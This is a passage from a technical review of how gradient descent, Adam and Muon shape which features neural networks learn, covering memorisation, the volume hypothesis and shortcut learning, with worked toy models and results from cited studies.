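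The approach also worked for memorised tasks. Bernstein and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of number pairs, where each list followed a linear rule that the network had to infer from the list. When the training data contained few rules, this in-context learning faded as the network memorised them. Removing the flat directions from the MLP block in the second of its three layers restored about half of the performance on new rules that the network had lost since its peak, but lowered accuracy somewhat on the old ones. The same edit anywhere else in the network worsened performance on both new and old rules.

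### A model with an exact answer

To calculate when such an edit helps, Bernstein and colleagues devised a linear model in which each example has r informative features and a "barcode" of d random numbers. The barcode plays the part of the speckle, since it has nothing to do with the true label but can help to fit a wrong one. They fit the model to n examples by least squares and then delete its barcode weights. On new examples with correct labels, the expected squared error falls by

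V × d / (n − r − d − 1)

where V is the variance of the errors in the training labels. For a single label of 1 or −1 that is wrong with probability ρ, V is 4ρ(1 − ρ), or 0.36 if 10% of the labels are wrong. With 1,000 examples and one informative feature, deleting a barcode of 100 numbers lowers the error by 0.04, and deleting one of 500 numbers lowers it by 0.36. For comparison, a model that always answered zero would have an error of 1.

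The formula requires n to be larger than r + d + 1, so the linear model has fewer weights than examples. It therefore cannot fit every wrong label, unlike the overparameterised networks it is meant to explain.

In a real network, nobody knows in advance which weights belong to the barcode, so the edit has to rely on curvature. In the linear model, this works cleanly only for informative features whose variance is greater than

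1 + √(d/(n − r))

where each barcode number has a variance of 1. With 1,000 examples and 500 barcode numbers, the threshold is about 1.7. The direction of a weaker feature blends with those of the barcode, so removing the flat directions removes part of the feature too. When few labels are wrong, it is then best to remove nothing, and when many are wrong, it is best to remove some of the flat directions. A rare feature has a low variance even if it is large where it occurs, which may be why the language model lost its rarest facts.

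### What the location leaves open

Bernstein and colleagues warn that the separation may look different in larger networks. Their transformer's internal signals have only 32 numbers per position, and they ignored interactions between layers. Merullo and colleagues worked with much larger models but had to approximate the curvature. They do not claim that the edit erases memories for good, since further training might bring them back.

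Merullo and colleagues trained several vision transformers that differed only in weight decay, and the flat and sharp components were usually more specialised in the models with more of it. Some of the separation between shared and memorised patterns may therefore come from weight decay, which is an explicit penalty, rather than from gradient descent itself.

Even a clean separation would not show what caused the learning. Suppose the toy model has fitted correct labels by memorisation alone, with private weights of 1 and a shared weight of 0. Its curvature is the same as before, because curvature here depends only on the inputs. Keeping only the sharpest direction changes the private weights to 0.2 and the shared weight to 0.8, which is the solution that gradient descent reaches from zero. The edited model would rely mainly on the shared feature, although the original model had not used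 it.

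## Is gradient descent the cause, and do other optimisers differ?

Gradient descent may have little to do with why trained networks rely on shared features. Perhaps most weight settings that fit a training set rely on them, so almost any search method would find such a setting. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) defended this view, known as the volume hypothesis, in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*. The hypothesis is that, among weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill a much larger volume than those that generalise badly.

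### Guessing the weights

The toy model shows why this is plausible. Suppose we draw all six weights at random, and redraw them all until the model classifies the four training examples correctly. With every label treated as 1, example i is correct when pᵢ + c > 0, or equivalently pᵢ > −c. If the weights come independently from one continuous distribution that is symmetric around zero, then −c and the four private weights are five independent draws from that distribution. All four examples are correct exactly when −c is the smallest of the five, which has probability 1/5.

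For a new example with its own private weight to be correct as well, −c must be the smallest of six draws, which has a probability of 1/6. A guessed model that fits the training examples therefore classifies the new one correctly with a probability of (1/6)/(1/5), or about 83%. With m training examples, the accuracy is

(m + 1)/(m + 2)

Without the shared feature, guessing weights at random fits four examples once in 16 tries, and the weights that fit are then 50% accurate on new examples. So a preference for shared features can arise without gradients, because one large shared weight fits every example, while memorising needs a suitable random weight for each. Gradient descent from zero still does better than guessing, because it leaves the new example's private weight at zero, whereas guessing gives that weight a random value that sometimes outweighs the shared one.

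Real networks also have far more weight settings for some functions than for others. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, drew random weights for a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. The network could express almost all of the 2¹²⁸ possible functions of those inputs. Some functions came up repeatedly, whereas even ten billion draws would almost certainly never repeat a function if all were equally likely. A curve that matched the frequencies implied that the functions' probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. The frequent functions were all simple, as measured by how far their lists of 128 outputs could be compressed.

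Valle Pérez and colleagues used this to limit the error on new data. Let P be the probability that a random network fits all m training labels, and let ε be the expected error of a network picked at random from those that do. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set,

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

In the toy model with 1,000 examples, P is 1/1,001, so with δ at 0.05 the error is at most 1.7%. Without the shared feature, P is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and the bound is a useless 51%. This bound separates the two cases much better than the coherence-based bound does. But to apply it to trained networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues had to assume that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) picks almost evenly from the weights that fit the data, which is the point in dispute.

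Chiang and colleagues tested guessing on images, using a version of LeNet, a small convolutional network, with more than 10,000 weights. They redrew all the weights at random between −1 and 1 until the network correctly classified all its training images, which were 2 to 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. The network was flexible enough to fit these images and still get 10,000 test images wrong, yet the guessed networks had about the same test accuracy as networks trained with SGD. In slides on the work, Chiang and colleagues add that the match holds only when the networks compared have similar training losses, measured after rescaling the weights. Without that restriction, SGD does much better, because most guessed networks have higher losses.

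The result also depends on the kind of network. *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that guessing still works with a different loss but fails with an "unbiased learner", a network without the usual preference for simple functions.

### What training adds

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the match between guessing and SGD to SGD's poor starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from the same wide range of weights as they used for guessing. A network with such large weights gives large outputs, so as soon as it classifies the training images correctly, its loss and gradients are small and training almost stops. Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with 2,000 LeNets per method and 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. Guessed networks averaged 82.8% test accuracy, while SGD reached 83.6% from the wide range and 96.3% from standard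 starting weights.

Starting SGD from guessed networks that already fitted the training images raised test accuracy in almost every case, so training added something that a random fitting network lacked. Widening the network improved SGD but barely affected guessing. Adding layers made guessing worse and either worsened SGD or left it unchanged, at least with so few training images.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) gives proofs for a simpler task, in which the learner reconstructs a table of numbers from a limited set of weighted sums of its entries. The true table has low rank, meaning that each row is a combination of the same few patterns. The learner represents its own table as a product of weight matrices.

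As the matrices get wider, a guessed table that fits the measurements becomes no more accurate on the rest than a table drawn without looking at the measurements. With Gaussian weights, the difference between their probabilities of success shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k, where k is the width. This happens because the entries of a very wide random product behave like independent random numbers, so the measured combinations carry no information about the others. But an earlier theorem guarantees that gradient descent recovers the table for two linear layers with small starting weights. Alexander and colleagues describe their result as the first formal proof that guessing can be worse than gradient descent.

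Depth, unlike width, helps guessing when the true table has rank one. A product of many random matrices is close to rank one, whatever the data, so almost any deep guess that fits the measurements is close to the true table. The probability of failure falls at least as fast as 1/d, where d is the number of layers. In experiments with tables of 25 numbers and 15 measurements, guessing got worse with width and better with depth, as the theorems predict. Gradient descent did well throughout with linear and tanh units.

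The theorems do not settle the question for practical networks, which are both wide and deep. The depth theorem covers only linear networks and, unlike the width theorem, rescales each random product to a fixed size. The width theorem also fixes in advance how closely a guess must fit the measurements, so a stricter requirement might make guessing work at any given width.

The amount of data also matters. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) estimated what guessing would find on training sets far too large for it to be practical. They restricted every weight to 1 or −1 and estimated how many weight settings give each accuracy, using a random walk that tends to avoid accuracy levels it has already visited often. The longest runs took almost four weeks. The table shows test accuracy on MNIST for a network with about 76,000 weights.

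| Training images | Typical network that fits them | Gradient training, all images at each step | Gradient training, small batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

As the amount of data grew, the advantage of training on all the images at once fell from 30 percentage points to 13.5, and it shrank at every increase in five of the six combinations of network and dataset. This may explain why experiments with a few dozen images count against the volume hypothesis while some larger ones support it. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) also argues that the size of the dataset changes which solutions have a large volume. Dataset size matters in the toy model too, where a guessed model misclassifies one new example in six after four training examples but about one in 1,000 after 1,000.

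Gradient descent is therefore one of at least two causes. A network's design already makes some shared patterns easy to represent, and training strengthens the preference for them, most clearly when data are scarce. The experiments that suppressed the gradient contributions of single examples also suggest that training plays a part, because they changed what a network memorised without changing its design or data.

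### Smooth functions, simple functions and common features

In two other explanations, gradient descent matters but something other than sharing sets the order of learning. One is spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn low-frequency functions first. "Frequency" here means how rapidly the output changes as the input changes, not how often a feature occurs. The other is that networks learn functions of increasing complexity. Kalimeris and colleagues found that networks trained with SGD at first made nearly the same predictions as the best linear classifier and only later used more complicated features.

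In many experiments, all three explanations predict the same result. For example, when some photographs in a training set are mislabelled, the rule behind the correct labels is fairly smooth, fairly simple and common to many examples. Fitting the wrong labels requires a function that changes abruptly at individual photographs. Each explanation therefore predicts that networks will learn the correct labels first.

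Testing whether frequency itself matters requires changing how many examples contain a pattern while keeping the pattern's smoothness and complexity fixed. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) came close to this by training a linear classifier on random numbers between 0 and 1, with labels unrelated to the inputs. The classes differed only in how common they were, so no class had a smoother or simpler rule than another. Gradient descent still fitted the common classes much faster. Kunstner and colleagues also note that the difference disappears if all the inputs are nearly orthogonal, because the model then learns each example independently. Being common therefore helps a class only if its examples change the same weights, as the shared-gradient explanation predicts.

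The number of examples that share a feature cannot be the full explanation either. In the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues with strings of binary digits, both features applied to every example, and the simpler one still dominated. A better test of the two explanations would train a network on a jagged rule that covers most of the examples and a smooth rule that covers a few. If only spectral bias mattered, the network would learn the smooth rule first, but if only the number of examples mattered, it would learn the jagged rule first.

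The linear rule from earlier suggests how sharing might combine with smoothness and simplicity. A feature of size s that appears in k examples grows in proportion to ks². If we take s to be how strongly the untrained network responds to the feature, smoothness and simplicity affect s, and sharing affects k. This would fit grokking, where the arithmetic rule covers every example but the network hardly responds to it at first. The formula is only a rough guide, because s changes as a deep network learns.

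### Adam and rare words

If gradient descent favours common features because they produce larger gradients, an optimiser that ignores gradient size should reduce their advantage. Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, roughly cancels out gradient size by dividing a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of its squared gradient. A weight with consistently small gradients therefore moves about as fast as one with large gradients. Without the averaging, Adam becomes sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of the gradient to choose the direction.

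In the toy model, sign descent moves the shared weight and the private weights equally fast. With a step size of 0.1, all of them reach 0.5 after five steps and the model fits its four training examples. The shared feature supplies half of the fit, compared with four fifths under gradient descent. With 1,000 examples, the shares would be half and 99.9%.

Switching to sign descent also makes the toy model more vulnerable to wrong labels. With one wrong label among the four and very small steps, the shared weight rises to a third and then falls back to zero, while the private weights end at 1, 1, 1 and −1. Gradient descent would have kept a shared weight of 0.4. The shared weight falls to zero under sign descent because the private weights of the correctly labelled examples keep growing at the same rate, however small their errors become.

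For rare words, however, the change is an advantage. Kunstner and colleagues explain this with a model in which each class k has its own weight w and a loss of w²/2, multiplied by the fraction πₖ of the data that belongs to the class. After t steps of gradient descent with step size α, the weight has shrunk by a factor of

(1 − απₖ)ᵗ

Under gradient descent with a step size of 1, the weight for a class that makes up 10% of the data halves in about seven steps, compared with about 6,900 for a class that makes up 0.01%. Under sign descent, both weights shrink at the same speed because the update does not depend on πₖ, the class's share of the data. Kunstner and colleagues also proved a version for classification. In that version, the loss on a class falls in proportion to 1/(πₖt) under gradient descent, but exponentially under sign descent, at a rate that does not depend on πₖ.

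A small GPT-2 language model trained on Wikipedia text showed the same pattern. When the tokens were sorted by frequency into groups that each made up about a tenth of the text, SGD made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam made progress on all of them. Each rare word has little effect on the overall loss, but rare words together make up much of the text, so the overall loss also fell slowly with SGD.

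Image networks usually train about equally well with gradient descent or Adam, but only because most image datasets have balanced classes. Kunstner and colleagues added about 10,000 new classes of five images each to MNIST by copying digits and putting a barcode in one corner. The new classes made up half of the data. Gradient descent made almost no progress on them, while Adam learned both the new and the original classes. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss also helped stochastic gradient descent, which supports the explanation that class imbalance causes the gap between the optimisers.

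These experiments mainly measure how fast the training loss falls, and memorising a rare word's few occurrences would also lower that loss. However, GPT-2's loss on held-out text showed a similar pattern.

### Adam and weaker features

*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares the features that gradient descent and Adam learn. In its main theoretical example, one class forms a single cluster and the other forms two. A straight line that uses only the first coordinate separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary is bent and uses both coordinates. Gradient descent turned all the units of a two-layer ReLU network towards the first coordinate and produced a straight boundary. Adam also turned some units towards the second coordinate and came closer to the best boundary, although this raised test accuracy by only about 0.3 percentage points.

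The differences were much larger when an easy feature stopped being reliable in the test data. Vasudeva and colleagues trained a network to tell zeros with a red patch in the corner from ones and twos with a green patch, then swapped the colours for testing. In another task, each image had a digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. The vehicle always indicated the correct label, and the digit did so 95% of the time. For this task, the table reports the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of digit and vehicle.

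| Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Digits with the patch colours swapped | 66.6% | 86.0% |
| Digit and vehicle, worst combination | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| The same, with the digit blacked out | 1.7% | 20.6% |
| The same, with both halves but after refitting the last layer on balanced data | 71.0% | 84.7% |

The last row shows that the SGD network had learned a lot about vehicles but hardly used it. The Adam network learned more and used more of what it learned, but still relied mostly on the digit. When the digit agreed with the label 99% of the time, neither optimiser produced a network that scored above 1% on the worst combination without refitting.

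These results are weaker evidence about frequency than they seem. The vehicle was the right clue in every training image and the digit in only 95%, so the number of examples cannot explain why SGD preferred the digit. Adam probably helped by giving more weight to a clue that was harder to learn, just as it does to a rare one.

Vasudeva and colleagues also fine-tuned pretrained networks on two image and two text datasets. Accuracy on the worst group was 1.7 to 9.7 percentage points higher with Adam than with gradient descent, but the largest gain varied a lot between runs. They do not claim that Adam is always better, and they cite earlier work by Zou and colleagues in which convolutional networks generalised better with gradient descent than with Adam on data designed to resemble images. The toy model with a wrong label shows one way this could happen.

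### Muon and rare facts

Adam rescales each weight separately, although a pattern in a network is usually spread over many weights. Muon, an optimiser from 2024, rescales whole patterns instead. The gradient for a weight matrix is itself a matrix, so it splits into modes, like the input-output relation in a deep linear network. Muon takes a running average of the gradient and sets all the nonzero singular values, which are the strengths of the modes, to 1:

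G = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … becomes u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In the earlier example of four objects with common, paired and unique properties, the modes had strengths of about 2.6, 1.7, 1 and 1, and a network with a hidden layer learned the strongest mode first. If a single layer started from zero and every mode grew by the same 0.1 per step, the weakest modes would be complete after 10 steps and the strongest after about 26.

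Muon does not remove every advantage of a shared feature, though. The toy model has only one output, so its gradient is a single row with one singular value. Muon would only rescale the whole step, so the shared weight would still grow four times as fast as each private one. Muon evens out common and rare patterns only when they lie along different singular directions.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* that facts in a language model lie along different directions. They describe some of the model's weight matrices as memories, each a sum with one term per fact. Each term links an input to an output, such as the United Nations headquarters to New York City. Frequent facts contribute large singular values and rare facts small ones, but Muon gives both the same size of update. The researchers prove that in a one-layer model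 of such a memory, Muon learns common and rare facts at similar rates however the network represents them. Adam can learn them at very different rates, depending on the representation.

They also trained language models with 160 million parameters, using Muon for different parts and Adam for the rest. Lower loss on held-out text is better.

| Parts trained with Muon | Loss after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
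| None | 3.924 |
| Attention weights that choose which positions to read | 3.893 |
| Attention weights that carry the content, and MLP blocks | 3.586 |
| All of these | 3.565 |

Nearly all of Muon's gain came from the parts of the model that other research has identified as stores of facts. Muon might improve those parts for other reasons, so the loss figures alone would not show that rare facts explain the gain. On a separate task with common and rare facts, both optimisers did well on the common ones, and Muon did better on the rare ones. Wang and colleagues also found that the trained weights had more even singular values with Muon.

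Muon's advantage over Adam is not universal. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) tested imbalanced classes and groups and found that Adam generalised only slightly worse than Muon, and sometimes better. Giving rare groups more weight in the loss had a stronger effect than Muon, but it requires knowing which examples belong to those groups. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026), which reviews this work, says the gains for minority groups appear early in training. Longer training might therefore narrow them.

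### Momentum, step size and batch size

Momentum adds a fraction of the previous step, often 0.9, to each new one. In the single-layer toy model, this doesn't change the balance between shared and private weights, because every step moves the shared weight four times as far as a private one, and so does any sum of steps. Momentum can matter in a network with more layers. *Towards Understanding How Momentum Improves Generalization in Deep Learning* (Jelassi and Li, 2022) studied a small convolutional network trained on examples that contain the same feature at different strengths. Gradient descent learned the feature from the strong examples and memorised the weak ones. With momentum, earlier gradients kept strengthening the shared feature, and the network learned it in the weak examples too.

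When Kunstner and colleagues trained the last layer of a small transformer, adding momentum helped, but it narrowed the gap between common and rare words less than switching to sign descent did.

A larger step size does not close that gap either. In their model of separate classes, a step size of 10 fits the class with 10% of the data in a single step, but the weight for the class with 0.01% still takes about 690 steps to halve. Above a step size of 20, the error on the common class grows at every step, so the common classes limit how fast gradient descent can learn the rare ones. Large steps can also change which features a nonlinear network learns. Andriushchenko and colleagues reported in 2023 that large steps lead SGD to features of lower rank, meaning fewer distinct patterns. This could strengthen the preference for shared features, although a network can also have few patterns because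 they are simple, not because many examples share them.

Small batches make the steps noisier, but the noise does not seem to cause the preference for shared features. Kunstner and colleagues found the same gap between common and rare classes when every step used the whole dataset. In the experiments by Pakman and colleagues, training on all the images at once usually gave higher test accuracy than small batches. But both of their methods used Adam, so they did not test plain gradient descent.

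Batch size matters more for Adam, because it affects how much of the frequency advantage Adam's rescaling removes. Vasudeva and colleagues found that with batches of 50, Adam's boundary was less bent than with the full dataset, though still more bent than SGD's. The toy model may explain why. If each batch contains one of m examples, a private weight has a nonzero gradient in only one step out of m. Its average gradient is then 1/m of what it would be if the gradient were nonzero at every step, but the square root of its average squared gradient is 1/√m of what it would be. Adam divides the first quantity by the second, so early in training the shared weight moves about √m times as fast as a private one. For 1,000 examples that is a factor of about 32, compared with 1 for Adam on the full dataset and 1,000 for gradient descent.

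## What happens when the shared feature is a shortcut?

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in most training examples but not when conditions change. The digit was a shortcut in the pictures of a digit above a vehicle that Vasudeva and colleagues used, and grass is one in photographs of cows. The cow's shape is the core feature, which determines the label even when the cow is on a beach. A cow on a beach and a meadow without cows are minority examples, because the shortcut predicts the wrong label for them.

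Shortcuts also occur in medical data. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) describes a set of chest X-rays in which most patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain, a treatment for the condition. A network that relies on the drain scores well on these images but is of little use for untreated patients.

A shortcut affects the average gradient in the same way as any other shared feature. Most examples push its weight up, and only the minority where the shortcut predicts the wrong label push it down.

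### A worked example

Suppose we train a linear model on 100 examples. Each contains a core feature of size 0.1, a shortcut of size 1 and a private feature of size 1. The shortcut points to the right label in 90 examples (the majority) and to the wrong one in 10 (the minority). If we again treat every label as 1, the shortcut is 1 in the majority examples and −1 in the minority examples.

Let c be the weight on the core feature and s the weight on the shortcut. Let a be the private weight of each majority example and b that of each minority example. A perfect fit requires

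0.1c + s + a = 1 and 0.1c − s + b = 1

Training from zero adds some multiple of each example to the weights, and the example's private weight equals that multiple. The other two weights are therefore

c = 0.1 × (90a + 10b) and s = 90a − 10b

The only solution is c ≈ 2.68, s ≈ 0.58, a ≈ 0.15 and b ≈ 1.31. This is the minimum-norm fit, and it is also the maximum-margin one because every example is a support vector.

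Although the core weight is the larger of the two, the core feature is so faint that it adds only 0.27 to the output. A new example gets an output of 0.27 + 0.58 = 0.85 if the shortcut is right. If the shortcut is wrong, the output is 0.27 − 0.58 = −0.31, and the model misclassifies the example. The model would also misclassify the ten minority examples in the training set if it hadn't memorised them with private weights of 1.31, which raise their outputs to 1. Training accuracy is therefore 100%.

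| Version of the example | Core weight | Shortcut weight | New output, shortcut right | New output, shortcut wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 2.68 | 0.58 | 0.85 | −0.31 |
| Core feature of size 1 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Private features of size 0.5 | 5.91 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.27 |
| No private features | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 80 of the majority examples removed | 1.67 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

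The model could have fitted the original data without the shortcut, but only with a sum of squared weights of at least 50, compared with 26.8 with the shortcut. When the core feature is as large as the shortcut, using the shortcut barely reduces this sum, because the core feature also fits the minority examples.

Without private features, the model cannot memorise the exceptions and has to use the core feature. With a step size of 0.1, it classifies the majority examples correctly after the first step but the minority examples only after about 1,630 steps. In the meantime, the shortcut weight rises to almost 0.8 and then slowly falls.

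### Why larger models can do worse

The rows with smaller or no private features suggest that a model with less room to memorise may treat minority examples better. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) reports this effect in experiments on two sets of images. In Waterbirds, birds are pasted onto backgrounds, with most waterbirds over water and most landbirds on land. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a celebrity is blond, and gender is the shortcut because only about 1% of the pictures show blond men.

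They divided each dataset into four groups, one for each combination of label and shortcut, and measured the error in the worst group. They gave small groups more weight in the loss so that every group counted equally. The table includes their artificial dataset, which has 3,000 examples and a core feature much noisier than the shortcut.

| Dataset | Worst-group test error, best small model | Worst-group test error, models that fit all the training data |
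|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| Artificial data | 28.5% | About 55% |

Average test error fell as the models grew, so someone looking only at the average would have chosen a large model. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the shortcut in the artificial data with noise, the larger models also did best on the worst group.

Their explanation is that large models favour solutions that memorise few examples. A model that uses the shortcut has to memorise only the minority. A model that uses a noisy core feature has to memorise every example in which the noise hides the label, and these occur in all the groups. In their linear model, the sum of squared weights therefore grows with the number of minority examples if the model uses the shortcut, and with the total number of examples if it uses the core feature. They proved that the worst-group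 error of a sufficiently large model is then at least two thirds, but the theorem requires the minority to be at most one example in 2,001, a much smaller share than in their experiments.

Giving minority examples more weight in the loss helps a small model but not a large one. A small model cannot memorise these examples, so it has to use the core feature to reduce their loss. A large model can bring the loss on every example close to zero, and the weighting does not affect which solution it reaches. In the worked example, the weighting would make the model fit the ten minority examples sooner but would not change its final weights.

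Deleting data works better. If we remove 80 of the 90 majority examples, the shortcut is right half the time and its weight stays at zero. After training on the remaining 20 examples, the core feature contributes only 0.17, but this has the right sign for every new example. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues trained a large network on 3.4% of the images, with equal numbers from each group. Its worst-group error was 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the images, and its average error was about the same. With balanced groups, larger networks did better on both measures. Larger size therefore does harm only when the shortcut is strong and has few exceptions.

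### When the core feature predicts perfectly

A shortcut can make a model more accurate if the core feature is too noisy to determine the label. But networks use the background to classify birds even though a bird's body determines what kind of bird it is. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied why this happens, using tasks where a linear rule based on the core features is always right and the shortcut is sometimes wrong. They found two causes, which they call geometric skew and statistical skew.

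Geometric skew arises because a rule that fits more examples usually needs larger weights. On MNIST digits, the norm of the smallest weights that separated the classes grew with the number of training examples. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect that larger training sets contain more unusual digits, but they take the growth as given. Using the core features to fit only the few minority examples therefore takes much smaller weights than using them to fit all the examples. The solution with the smallest weights uses the shortcut for the majority and the core features for the minority.

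Let R be the norm of the weights needed for the minority alone, divided by the norm needed for all the examples. If the shortcut has values of 1 and −1, its weight s in the maximum-margin solution satisfies

1 − 2√R ≤ s ≤ 1/R − 1

For example, s is at least 0.6 when R is 0.04 and at most 0.11 when R is 0.9. As the shortcut becomes more reliable, the minority shrinks, R falls and the model relies more on the shortcut.

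Statistical skew can occur even when the maximum-margin solution ignores the shortcut. Suppose the core feature and the shortcut each take values of 1 and −1, the core feature is always right, the shortcut is right with probability p > 1/2, and there is no noise. The maximum-margin boundary uses only the core feature. But in the first steps of training, the examples where the shortcut is right push its weight up more than the examples where it is wrong push it down. Once the model classifies every example correctly, the gradients become so small that training takes extremely long to remove the shortcut's influence.

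With the loss e⁻ᵘ, which behaves like the logistic loss late in training, we can solve this case exactly. The shortcut weight levels off at

½ ln(p/(1 − p))

which is about 1.1 when p is 0.9. The core weight keeps growing, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the training time. The shortcut weight is about 17% of the core weight at time 1,000 (steps times step size) and still about 8% at time one million. At time 1,000, the model would misclassify new minority examples only if their shortcut were about six times as strong as in training.

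Nagarajan and colleagues separated the two causes in an experiment. They made two copies of a set of images and added a shortcut that indicated the right label in one copy and the wrong label in the other. They then duplicated the images with the right shortcut until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates do not change which boundary has the largest margin, so they add no geometric skew. But networks trained on the unbalanced data relied more on the shortcut than networks trained on balanced data, on both MNIST and CIFAR10. Repeating an example gives that example more weight in the average gradient, and this affects what the network learns even if the copies contain nothing new.

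### Margins and models with few weights

A model can use a shortcut in this way even when it has fewer weights than training examples. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model with 300 weights on 1,000 examples. The core feature had size 1 and was always right, the shortcut had size 10 and was right 90% of the time, and the other 298 inputs were noise. The model fitted all the training data. On new examples, it was about 90% accurate where the shortcut was right and about 30% accurate where it was wrong. Training for 50,000 passes through the data did not close this gap.

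The model had too few weights to memorise 1,000 examples, but it only needed to memorise the minority of about 100. Adding up the noise in the minority examples gives a direction that raises their outputs in proportion to the number of noise inputs, while its effect on the majority grows only with the square root of that number. Puli and colleagues proved that the maximum-margin solution then depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature, provided the shortcut is large enough and the minority small enough. The shortcut's influence therefore depends on whether the model has enough weights to memorise the exceptions, which may take far fewer than memorising the whole dataset.

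Puli and colleagues attribute the model's use of the shortcut to a preference for large margins. An example's margin is its label times the model's output, and the maximum-margin solution requires every margin to reach 1 but allows any of them to be larger. A model that uses the shortcut has large margins on the majority and small ones on the minority, whereas the core feature alone could give every example the same margin. They therefore tested losses that rise again when a margin becomes too large. They proved that in their linear task, with fewer weights than examples, a model with equal margins on all the training data uses only the core feature.

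This proof does not explain what happens in overparameterised networks. In the worked example, all the training outputs are exactly 1, so the margins are already equal, and the model still uses the shortcut. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that when a model has enough weights, more than one solution has equal margins, so the case for their losses in large networks has to rest on experiments.

### Gradient starvation

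One of these losses came from research on gradient starvation, in which a feature the network learns early removes the error that would drive it to learn others. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. The worked example meets this definition, because the core weight is 2.68 with the shortcut and would be 5 without it.

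Pezeshki and colleagues proved that starvation occurs in a network that behaves like a linear model, trained with cross-entropy and a little weight decay, when two features of different strengths overlap in the training examples. As a remedy, they replaced weight decay with a penalty on the network's outputs, which they call spectral decoupling:

loss = log(1 + e⁻ᵘ) + (λ/2) × output²

The penalty stops the network from becoming very confident based on one feature, so the other features still get some gradient. In the linearised network, the penalty completely removes the interaction between features.

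One test of the penalty used coloured MNIST digits with two labels, one for 0 to 4 and one for 5 to 9. Colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with the penalty, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey digits. Both networks had learned the colour, since both got only 9.4% right when the images contained colour but no digit. The network trained with the penalty was less confident about colour, so the digit's shape could outweigh it.

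This test is weaker evidence for starvation than it seems. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of them, less than colour could. Even a perfect learner would have relied heavily on colour. Pezeshki and colleagues also chose the penalty's strength using the test conditions, which they warn is not generally possible.

On CelebA, where hair colour determines the label, a variant of the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 40.35% to 83.24% but lowered average accuracy by three percentage points. Puli and colleagues later tested a version of the penalty on three datasets, with separate settings for each class because the classes differed in size. In the third, CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic online comments, and the shortcut is the mention of groups such as women or Muslims. The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over two runs.

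| Training method | How they chose the settings | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Worst-group accuracy | 72.8% | 70.8% | 60.1% |
| Output penalty | Worst-group accuracy | 81.4% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Ordinary | Average accuracy across classes | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| Output penalty | Average accuracy across classes | 70.3% | 78.7% | 67.8% |

The penalty helped in every case, but the settings used for ordinary training also mattered a great deal. Ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy on CelebA of 40% in one study and 73% in the other. Puli and colleagues found that a large step size and strong weight decay kept the margins from growing, and they suggest that this partly imitates the effect of their loss functions.

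They also dispute that starvation explains why the penalty works. The penalty helps in their linear task even though that task violates an assumption in the proof by Pezeshki and colleagues. The two explanations are hard to separate in practice because both involve large outputs on the majority examples, which are the unequal margins in one explanation and the cause of the missing gradient in the other.

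Starvation can help when the dominant feature is as reliable in new data as in the training set, because it keeps the network from learning weaker features that would only lead to overfitting.

### How easily a network can extract a feature

A network can come to rely on a shortcut because the shortcut is right more often or because it affects the network more strongly. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call the first property predictivity and the second availability, and varied them separately. Each of their artificial examples contained two features and no other noise. The core feature gave the right label 90% of the time. The shortcut did so less often, but the researchers could make it many times larger. They compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier, which also uses the shortcut to some extent.

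Networks relied too much on a shortcut that was larger than the core feature, even when the shortcut was less predictive. For instance, a shortcut that was right 85% of the time and 64 times as large as the core feature clearly biased the networks, and adding layers increased the bias. Networks with ReLU or tanh units were more biased than linear ones, which stayed close to the best classifier.

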